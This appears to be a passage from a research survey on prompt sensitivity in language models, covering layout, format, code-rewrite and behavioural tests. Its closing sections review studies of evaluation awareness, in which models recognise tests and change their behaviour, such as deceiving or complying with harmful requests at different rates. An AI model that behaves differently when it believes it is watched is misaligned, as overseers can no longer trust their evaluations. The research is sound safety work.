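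Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, describe a similar pattern in factual questions. They trained a language model to reword questions so that the meaning stays the same but other models get them wrong. They then traced three of the resulting failures through the layers of Qwen2.5-3B. For a question $q$ and layer $\ell$, they used the logit lens to compute

$$\Delta_\ell(q) = \log \frac{P_\ell(y^{+} \mid q)}{P_\ell(y^{-} \mid q)}$$

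where $P_\ell$ is the probability that the logit lens gives at that layer, $y^{+}$ the first token of the correct answer, and $y^{-}$ the first token of the wrong answer that the rewording produced. A positive value means that the model prefers the correct answer at that layer.

Two of the cases are rewordings of one question, whose correct answer is "Greek". In the early and middle layers, $\Delta$ differed little between the original and the rewordings. In the later layers, the model moved towards "Greek" on the original, but towards "film" on one rewording and "English" on the other. In the third case, the model replaced "Spanish" with "unknown". Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to a late shift in preference rather than a breakdown in the early processing of the question, though they offer the analysis as a diagnosis and not as proof of the cause.

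Negation provides more cases. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compares asking a model whether an answer is correct with asking whether it is incorrect. Like the two questions about a quorum, these differ only in that "yes" and "no" trade places. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the AUC of the model's verdicts fell from 0.757 to 0.351, worse than guessing, when the question used "incorrect". The AUC of a readout of its hidden states fell only from 0.779 to 0.733. For Qwen2.5-14B, the readout's AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.441, while that of the verdicts fell only from 0.731 to 0.689.

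### The argument that the model understood both prompts

Findings like these suggest an attractive explanation of prompt sensitivity:

1. At some layer, a reading of the hidden states gives the same result for both wordings.
2. The reading reports what is in the states and adds nothing of its own.
3. The model uses what the reading reports to produce its answer.
4. So the model understood both wordings alike, and went wrong only in producing the answer.
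5. The cases examined are typical, so most prompt sensitivity is of this kind.

Faghih and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the model. They argue that a model that gets at least one rewording right is able to answer the question, and that it fails on other rewordings because it retrieves the knowledge inconsistently. But some successes are luck. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing right under each of eight wordings will succeed at least once 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$).

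#### Whether the reading tool adds something

Two prompts can give the same reading even when the model's internal states differ. In the counting study, the feed-forward block in layer 26 computes its output only from the last token's current state. It changed the highest-scoring number from 10 to 14 under one wording but not the other, so the states it received must have differed. Venkatesh also places the trigger before layer 26. The block pushed towards 14 under both wordings, by 1.75 and 1.06 on the model's scoring scale, so the difference was one of degree, which can't be seen from the highest-scoring number alone.

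The reading of 10 may be a default that happens to be right for ten apples rather than a count, because 10 was still the highest-scoring number before layer 26 when the list had eleven or twelve apples. The probe did distinguish lists of different lengths, but its 13 prompts listed only apples, so the number of apples always equalled the length of the list. A probe that detected length would have scored just as well. Testing lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would show whether the probe detects the number of apples or the length of the list.

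The logit lens is also hard to interpret in early layers, because their states are not yet in a form the output step can use. In Llama-3.2-3B, it first predicted a number about 79% of the way through the layers. If the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B are equally unreadable, $\Delta$ could be similar there for almost any two questions. The divergence in the later layers was certain, because Yu and colleagues chose cases where the answers differed and took $y^{-}$ from the wrong answer. Running the same analysis on two questions with different meanings would show whether early agreement is specific to rewordings.

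The output also contains much of what a probe detects. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596. A successful probe is therefore only weak evidence that the model's internal states encode a better answer than its output.

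#### Whether the model uses the state

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) directly tests whether models trained to deceive in some situations use their internal information about the true answer. A linear probe could recover the true answer perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of a Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The intervention added the same amount on every trial, so it can't rule out that the model uses the information in some other way.

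Venkatesh has better evidence that the feed-forward block in layer 26 affects the model's answer than that the count does. Replacing the block's output with its average over lists of different words changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. But if the block were the only thing keeping a correct count from reaching the output, the answer should have become 10.

#### Whether a few cases generalise

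The explanation doesn't even fit all five wordings of the counting instruction. Three of them led to wrong answers, and in two of those three the highest-scoring number was already wrong before layer 26. The highest-scoring number changed from correct to wrong only for "Count the number of times".

The three cases in *Hallucination-R1* come from only two original questions. They also call for extra caution because *Hallucination-R1* rewarded its rewording model for causing errors, which also favours changes to the question's meaning that the automatic judge fails to detect. People accepted 83% of single rewordings in a TruthfulQA sample as equivalent, while the judge accepted 87% on the full set.

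Larger studies have tested whether hidden states contain correct answers that models fail to give. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that models encode information about the truth of their outputs, but the signal generalizes only between tasks that need similar skills.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a signal could improve accuracy. They placed each candidate answer after its question and recorded the hidden state at the last token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They averaged the difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers across 50 labelled questions, which gave a direction. On new questions, they chose the candidate whose state lay furthest in that direction. Across five models, this method's accuracy on the science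 benchmark ARC-Challenge ranged from 44.7% to 80.0%, compared with 35% to 48% for the models' own output.

However, they used "output" to mean the probability that a model gave to the text of each option, adjusted for length. A model might do better if it could answer with a letter, so part of the gap may come from the way of asking. The advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. The model produced five answers to each trivia question in TriviaQA, and the direction fitted to ARC-Challenge picked one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% without the direction, although a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between these longer answers and the short ones used to fit the direction.

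The largest gains, of 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models may encode more truth on these questions than they express. But a direction fitted to labelled examples may also capture how the benchmark tends to phrase its correct answers, and the model's ordinary output isn't fitted to those examples. In the three smallest models, the direction fitted to ARC-Challenge gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA.

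Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models hold more information about correctness than their output uses. Even if they do, this doesn't settle whether models recognise two wordings as the same question, because recognising a question doesn't require knowing the answer. A person could see that two questions both ask for the population of Lyon and still guess a different number each time. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. In that paper, hidden states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by about three points at most.

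### Different failures, different repairs

The distinction still matters when fixing a model. If a typo splits a word into tokens that the model never recombines, the model has failed to recognise the question. Correcting the spelling before the prompt reaches the model or training on misspelled text would help. Changing a late layer would not, because the information that layer needs is missing.

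If the model recognises the question but answers inconsistently, the intervention should target the step that produces the answer. Venkatesh makes the same distinction, recommending better training or a better architecture when the count is missing, and a search for the responsible component when the count is present but blocked. Finding that component doesn't guarantee a repair, though. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the block that wrote the wrong number did not produce the right answer for any of the six list lengths tested. If the model hasn't learned the answer, making it consistent will at best produce the same wrong answer every time.

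Training on many wordings may help with both kinds of failure, so a developer can try it without first diagnosing which one a model has. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reworded questions paired with the correct answers, then tested it on up to eight new rewordings of each question. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model became more consistent, but the number of questions it could answer at all did not increase. Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses.

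*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt, without using correct answers. The training also made the versions' hidden states more similar on 10 of 11 datasets, raising their cosine similarity by 0.040 on average. But those states come from the final layer, immediately before the answer, where more similar answers would make the states more similar anyway. An increase at a middle layer would be better evidence that the model had become better at recognising the question.

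A tester can ask a closed model to restate each prompt in its own words before answering. If the restatements match and the answers still differ, the error probably occurs when the model answers. The check isn't conclusive, because asking for a restatement changes the prompt and may change how the model processes the question.

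## When the layout changes and the words do not

Some of the largest effects in the literature come from changes to a prompt's layout. These edits seem the least likely to change its meaning, because the words stay the same. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that a question means the same thing after "Question:" as after "QUESTION -".

### A grammar of layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar that generates layouts. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields, for example with a line break or "||", and label list items with letters, digits or Roman numerals.

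Sclar and colleagues count two layouts as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors. The layouts may differ in separators, spacing, numbering style and capitalization. Synonyms are excluded to be safe, so replacing "Passage" with "Text" would break the equivalence. They write that this strictness "allows us to assume" that equivalent layouts have the same meaning, which is a sensible assumption but not one the grammar proves.

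They measured sensitivity by the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the layouts $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

Adding layouts can raise the true spread but not lower it, so a spread measured over ten layouts isn't comparable with one measured over hundreds. With ten random layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. A search over 320 layouts per task found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum was 56.2.

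In one task, the model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The software chose whichever of the four labels the model gave the highest probability, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The score of 4.3% suggests that the colons biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

The layout also affected the model's hidden state. A classifier given 100 numbers summarising that state at the last layer could tell which of ten layouts a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task.

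Newer models can still be sensitive to layout. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between worked examples. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU varied by 16 to 29 points in four open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so most characters lowered its score far less than "?" did.

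By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that the prompt had almost no effect on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Ku used 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with a bare prompt, an expert persona that prescribed a method, or an instruction to reply with one letter. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across these prompts, but both models scored about 98%, which left little room for variation.

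### The same options in another order

In pair (c), Paris is option A in the first prompt and option D in the second, so a tester who requires the same letter both times would fail a model that answers both prompts correctly.

The fix is to state how the answer should change. Let $x$ be the first prompt, $x'$ the second and $f$ the model. Let $\sigma$ be the rule that turns each old letter into the new letter of the same option. The model passes if

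$$f(x') = \sigma(f(x))$$

For pair (c), $\sigma$ swaps A with D and B with C. A model that responds "A" to both prompts fails, because it has chosen Paris and then Rome. Mathematicians call an output invariant if it should stay the same when the input changes, and equivariant if it should change in a corresponding way. Most rewording tests check invariance. The two questions about a quorum need a test of equivariance, with a $\sigma$ that swaps "yes" and "no".

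The choice of $\sigma$ needs a limit, because with a suitable $\sigma$ any two questions would be equivalent. For example, a rule that turns "Paris" into "Madrid" would make asking for the capital of France equivalent to asking for the capital of Spain. A reasonable limit is that the tester must be able to write $\sigma$ down from the edit alone, without knowing the correct answer. The tester can see from the edit that option A has moved to D, but would need to know the capital of Spain to turn "Paris" into "Madrid".

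Reordering the options can break a multiple-choice question. "All of the above" makes sense only in last place, and the letters in "Both A and B" must be updated to match the new order. A program that shuffles options without checking for these cases will produce some broken questions, and the model's responses to those are not evidence of instability.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option of every MMLU question at A, then at B, then at C, then at D. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst placements when the prompt had no worked examples.

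| Model | Answering directly | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points with five worked examples and no reasoning. Larger models generally did better, and models with extended reasoning were almost unaffected. Results were worse outside English. GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with step-by-step reasoning.

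A gap of zero wouldn't show that the model always chooses the same option, since the measure detects only a preference for some positions. *Bits or permutations* (2026) separates the two with an exact formula for tests in which every option appears equally often under every letter. Let $F$ be the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between orders. On the other questions the model sticks with one option, so its letters come out evenly. If it picks A at a rate $a$ on the questions that change, then with four options its overall rate of A is

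$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-F) + Fa = \tfrac{1}{4} + F\left(a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

Suppose reordering the options changes a model's answer on one question in five, and the model picks A on 25% of the other questions. If it picks A on 55% of the questions that change, its overall rate of picking A is 31%. If it picks A on 25% of them, the overall rate is 25%, and a tester who only counts letters will miss that a fifth of the choices depend on the order.

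Layout changes can still affect frontier models' scores. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that shuffling the answer options in one benchmark changed Grok 4's score by more than random sampling would explain.

Moving Paris from A to D changes both its letter and its place in the list, so the shuffle alone can't show which change matters. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers in a 2024 study attributed the bias mainly to the letters. When they removed the letters and scored the text of the options, a measure of GPT-3.5's imbalance between positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0. *GYROval* describes the direction of the bias as still in dispute.

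### Wrong answers and unread answers

A model may give the same answer under every layout, but sometimes in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates varied the instructions as well as the layout, so Sclar and colleagues would not count them as equivalent.

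The conventional method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Hua and colleagues also had the models write responses and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the recorded answer. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when Gemini judged the responses.

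Rankings became steadier too. These are the average rank correlations between templates for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

One template tells the model to respond with "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. The most probable first word is then "I", so comparing the probabilities of the options at that point compares continuations that the model was unlikely to write. A language model judge is one remedy, but on the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings that were just as stable (0.96 for both).

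The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and how the models answer, because they wrote responses for the judge but not for the conventional method. It shows that comparing option probabilities can be badly unreliable, but not that models always choose the same answer.

Changing the template can change whether a model answers a particular question correctly, even when average accuracy barely moves. In a human check by Hua and colleagues, three students marked responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were right under every template or wrong under every template, compared with 52% on GPQA. Nearly half the GPQA questions therefore changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues read these figures as a sign that templates have minimal impact, which is fair for average accuracy but not for individual GPQA questions.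 Sadrieh likewise found that the interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples.

Judges are also sensitive to wording, as the *Prompt Lottery* study showed. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions reversed its preferred response in 5 of 20 cases, but choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing one response with a recorded answer. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed well with people overall (kappa of 0.92), but less well on questions about stories (0.67).

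Studies that report large format effects therefore need to show that their software could read the responses. Sclar and colleagues found that changing one element of a layout moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the start of the response had to match the answer exactly, but in 11% when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers. The padding losses in *Brittlebench* may also reflect responses that the software could not read.

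*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) directly recorded whether software could read models' responses, using five wrappers that put different instructions and markers around the same question. The gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over seven benchmarks, was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. One wrapper requested a single JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, and included the instruction "No markdown", but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with the markdown symbols that open a code block. The software could read 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%.

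Whether Phi-4 failed the task depends on what the score is used for. The prompt asked for bare JSON, so a developer whose program crashes on the extra symbols can reasonably call the response a failure. But someone who wants to know how well the model answers science questions learns almost nothing from the score, because the software couldn't parse about 97% of the responses. Reporting accuracy separately from the share of responses the software can parse serves both readers, provided that a more tolerant scorer measures the accuracy, since multiplying or dividing the strict scores won't recover it.

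Mehta also reports a correlation of 0.825 between readability and accuracy. Some of this correlation follows from the scoring, which counts unreadable responses as wrong, so accuracy can't exceed readability. The responses stopped at 24 tokens, which may have cut off answers that were supposed to follow reasoning. Asking for JSON is also different from asking for reasoning followed by an answer, so these wrappers were not equivalent by intent.

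### Program code, where equivalence is provable

Rewording tests have repeatedly met the objections that the pairs may not be equivalent and that the scoring may be at fault. A test that uses program code can largely avoid both problems.

Before running a program, a computer splits it into units defined by the programming language's grammar. It splits both "x+1" and "x + 1" into a name, an operator and a number. The spaces have no further effect, so the two versions must do the same thing. A language model's tokenizer does not follow that grammar. It splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but ". factorial" into "." and " factorial".

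*TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tests models on this mismatch with 24 rewrite rules for Java and Python. Eighteen add a space where the grammar ignores it, and six change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". Nine models then fixed bugs, summarised programs or translated them into the other language. The researchers had the model turn each summary back into code, so that they could judge every result by running tests on a program rather than by comparing wording.

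Most rules changed average accuracy across all models only slightly, by −2.9 to +0.3 points. The worst case was Llama-8B on Java, which fell from 43.2% to 34.9% when every operator had a space after it. Individual results changed much more than the averages. When a rule altered an input, the outcome switched between right and wrong in 9.26% of cases for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling explains little of this. Larger models were usually steadier, but even for the best of them, Qwen-32B, the outcome changed on 5.7% of inputs with altered spacing.

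These percentages are smaller than the dramatic figures from 2023, but they are more convincing as evidence that models react to surface form.

The cause is less certain. Models were more sensitive when a rewrite changed how the tokenizer split a name (10.8% against 6.6% for DeepSeek-33B under the naming rules). But the rewritten forms are also rare, and unfamiliar text might cause trouble however the tokenizer splits it. In Java code on GitHub, for example, an empty pair of parentheses appears about 700 times as often without a space inside as with one.

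Li, Deng and Nie also compared Qwen-32B's hidden states before and after each rewrite, at the last token of the altered part of the code. The cosine similarity was near 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers, and fell again at the output, as one would expect if the middle layers represent what the code means. For two of the spacing rules, however, it stayed low even in the middle layers. One of these, the space inside empty parentheses, was also among the rules that most often changed the outcome. As in *Brittlebench*, there is no baseline similarity from edits that change the meaning.

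Changing a name provably preserves a program's behaviour only if the new name isn't already in use and every reference changes with it. Even then, the prompts that contain the two programs may not be equivalent, because the names can give a reader different information. Programmers conventionally write constants in capitals, so renaming an ordinary variable "TRIANGLE_AREA" wrongly suggests that its value never changes. A model summarising the renamed program loses a little evidence.

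No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. *TOKDRIFT* avoids this problem by starting from one program and applying rules that are known to preserve its behavior.

English has no counterpart to those rules. No official grammar lists the differences a reader must ignore, and a machine can't run two sentences and compare their behaviour. Capitals usually don't change a word's meaning, but they distinguish "Polish" from "polish" and "US" from "us". Sclar and colleagues' grammar resembles the definition of a programming language, but no compiler discards the separators, so whether they are ignored depends on the reader.

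### Layouts that carry information

Sometimes the position of the words is part of the message. This table shows the hours two people worked:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | |
| Ben | | 5 |

If an edit removes the column lines and reduces each run of spaces to one, the rows become "Ann 3" and "Ben 5". Every word and number is still there, but nobody can tell who worked on Tuesday. Gold-answer equivalence correctly counts the two versions as different because the edit removed information that a solver needs, while a rule that treats all spacing as harmless would count them as the same.

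Indentation can also change what a Python program does. Moving the line "print(total)" four spaces to the right can put it inside a loop, so the program prints a running total instead of the final one. None of the *TOKDRIFT* rules change indentation.

The character between worked examples is a less obvious case. A line break marks the boundary between examples well, but a space marks it badly because spaces also occur inside the examples. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average accuracy over all the separators on a common-sense benchmark rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. So part of the lost accuracy probably came from unclear boundaries rather than from a reaction to an irrelevant symbol. Still, a person would work out the boundaries from the repeated pattern, and it's reasonable to expect a model to do the same.

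Prompts can also specify the layout of the response. Changing this layout should change the form of the response but not the answer in it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and searched the text for an answer whenever the requested structure was faulty. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points, even when nothing forced their output into the format. Three recent commercial models gained slightly. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that the tasks were too easy for such models, and reports a loss of 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

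The scoring was tolerant, so the explanation for Phi-4 does not apply here, and these losses are mostly real. Most of them disappeared when a model could answer freely first and then convert its answer to the required format. The models could evidently solve many of the problems and produce the format, but did worse when they did both at once.

Even the lettered options in pair (c) carry some information beyond the question, since they suggest that it comes from a test.

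## Behavioural tests that have no correct answer

Testers also study a model's conduct and values, for example whether it lies, flatters people or refuses harmful requests. Gold-answer equivalence often can't be applied to these tests, because reasonable people may disagree about the best response. Intent is also harder to identify, because the tester usually writes as a character. In a prompt asking for help to spread a rumour, the character wants the help, while the tester wants to see what the model does. Two versions of the prompt can express the character's intent equally well but differ in how plainly they reveal the tester's.

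### Two checks of rewording

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, built ProtectionBench, a benchmark of choices with 285 prompts based on 34 physical scenarios. In each scenario, a person or animal is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model has to say whether it would first lead the dog out or pick up the e-book reader. Whichever it leaves will stay in the water for another minute.

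Li and colleagues recorded which side faces the greater physical consequence, but they call this label "not a normative gold action", so a model that leads the dog out first hasn't made a mistake. The label can still partly replace a gold answer when checking whether two prompts are equivalent, since a rewording that changed which side was at greater risk would clearly be a different prompt. But prompts with the same label can still differ in ways that matter. Replacing the dog with a small girl keeps the label, yet somebody could sensibly rescue the reader before the dog but not before the girl.

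To find out whether their results depended on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every prompt without changing the facts or the order of the two options. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and substantially changed the wording. Both accepted 262 of the 285 rewrites, and the researchers read 50 of those without finding a change of meaning. Four models then answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal first.

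| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, as do the four intervals for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model chose the person or animal at least once. The check makes an average shift of more than about nine points unlikely for the first three models, but a drop of 22 points is still possible for Jev. The intervals are wide because the 262 prompts are variations on only 34 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 262 independent prompts would.

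As with benchmark accuracy, a stable average can hide changes that cancel out. Comparing the four responses to each original prompt with the four responses to its reworded version would help detect them. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of rewrite they tested.

The study also included ten clear-cut prompts in which the living creature was in greater danger, such as a cat falling from a high balcony while a cup fell towards a padded box. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi chose the creature in 95% to 100% of responses to these prompts, a rise of about 80 points, compared with the shift of one to three points from rewording. Ten prompts are not many, but the difference is large, and these three models evidently respond far more to the facts of the scene than to this sort of rewording.

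A small team took the opposite approach in a five-day project in 2026, using many kinds of rewording but only seven original prompts. They tested 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Each prompt had 26 variations, ranging from typos to changes of tone. The results were noisy and mostly inconsistent. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and changes of tone did not reliably matter more than typos. For sycophancy, rewording a prompt generally changed the scores more than repeating it did, but this was less clear for the other two behaviours.

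With four responses per variation, the project could detect only large effects on a single prompt. Suppose a model lies half the time, however a question is worded. By chance alone, its four responses will be all honest or all dishonest for about one variation in eight. The project tested 78 combinations of variation and behaviour, so even if no variation had any effect, about four combinations would pass the usual 5% significance test. The project is therefore a reason to run a larger study, but its failure to find a pattern isn't evidence that models are stable.

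One effect that did recur was that models became more sycophantic when a request was presented as hypothetical. The effect was larger in less capable models, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that difference. But calling a request hypothetical does more than reword it, because it suggests that nothing depends on the response.

### Prompts that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to distinguish tests from ordinary use, in its words, behaviour or hidden states. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this tendency has increased as the leading models have become more capable.

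A model can recognise a test without acting on it. According to cheema, Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during a behavioural audit. A judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

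Evaluation awareness limits what a stable result can prove. If a model classifies both the original prompt and its rewording as tests, it may respond the same way to both but behave differently in real use. The ProtectionBench prompts don't mention a benchmark, but a choice between a dog and an e-book reader that includes the exact depth of the water still reads like a puzzle, even when paraphrased.

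Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to change how realistic a prompt looks while keeping the request. They started from 371 role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Score the prompt with a probe that reads the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. Earlier researchers had trained the probe to tell tests from real use, and a higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use.
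2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions, and keep the one with the highest score, or the original if none scores higher.
3. Give both versions to six models, and have other models label each response as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

The researchers also checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that the intent was the same. The share of prompts that the probe classed as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classed most of the rewritten prompts as tests. Behaviour changed much more. The table shows the change in each kind of response, in percentage points.

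| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

None of the changes for GPT-OSS-20B was statistically significant. Xiong and colleagues caution that Llama may have had an advantage, because they chose the rewrites to suit a probe of Llama's hidden states.

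Here the models deceived less when the prompts looked more real, which is the opposite of the common worry that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test, but one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation, that the rewrite changed the task. In the original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread false rumours about a co-worker, Emily, and has to answer a colleague's question about her. In the rewrite, someone competing with Emily for a promotion asks the model what to say to make her look bad.

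The facts of the story are nearly the same, but the task has changed from speaking as a liar to advising one. A deceptive reply to the original prompt may just be the model playing its role well. Refusing makes more sense in the rewrite, where the person asking might use the advice against a real colleague. At least in this example, the two prompts don't express the same intent, and the model's behaviour could have changed for that reason rather than because it detected a test.

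A tester can instead leave the request unchanged and add a sentence about the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response.

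Opposite descriptions of the situation therefore had almost the same effect, perhaps because both sentences imply that the response matters. A tester who had tried only the sentence about the grader might have concluded that models behave better in tests. Adding that the situation was hypothetical made no difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. In a separate experiment with one DeepSeek model, the same addition reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed, because the drop in refusals was mostly offset by a rise in ambiguous responses.

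Test-like wording can also change the style of a response more than its accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks phrased as an exam and as a working request. The exam phrasing lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. But the exam prompt also included an instruction to show its work, while the working request included an instruction to give only the answer, so the model was following instructions when it wrote more for the exam prompt.

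### Format or context

A probe meant to measure how test-like a prompt seems to a model may detect only the prompt's layout, because most benchmark questions follow rigid templates and most ordinary requests don't.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying a prompt's purpose and format independently. She first trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length. She then used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table shows how often the probe labelled each kind of prompt as a test, before and after she added the two missing combinations of purpose and format to its training data.

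| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's scores tracked format almost perfectly, regardless of purpose. A formal, academic tone without the template had almost no effect. This casts doubt on the scores that Xiong and colleagues used, although their probe came from a larger model and different training data. They instructed Claude to remove headings, labels and lists when rewriting, which would change the scores of a probe that detects format.

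The success of paired training is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested the new probe on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data. All the ordinary requests in benchmark format came from DeepSeek-V3, while the real benchmark questions did not, so the probe could have learned to recognise DeepSeek's writing. The conversational tests were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, a rough substitute for a real test in chat form. A fairer check would use new sources for all four kinds of prompt.

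The 94.5% is also open to question, because counting the probe's label as an error assumes that the prompt keeps its original purpose after the rewrite. A reader who sees only the text cannot know that purpose. If a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, and the rewrite offers four methods labelled A to D, most people would also take the new version for a quiz question.

Larger models seem to use more than format to tell tests from real use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with between one and about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain why. In models below five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons they gave concerned format or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about another 35% involved recognising a known benchmark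 or working out what the prompt was for.

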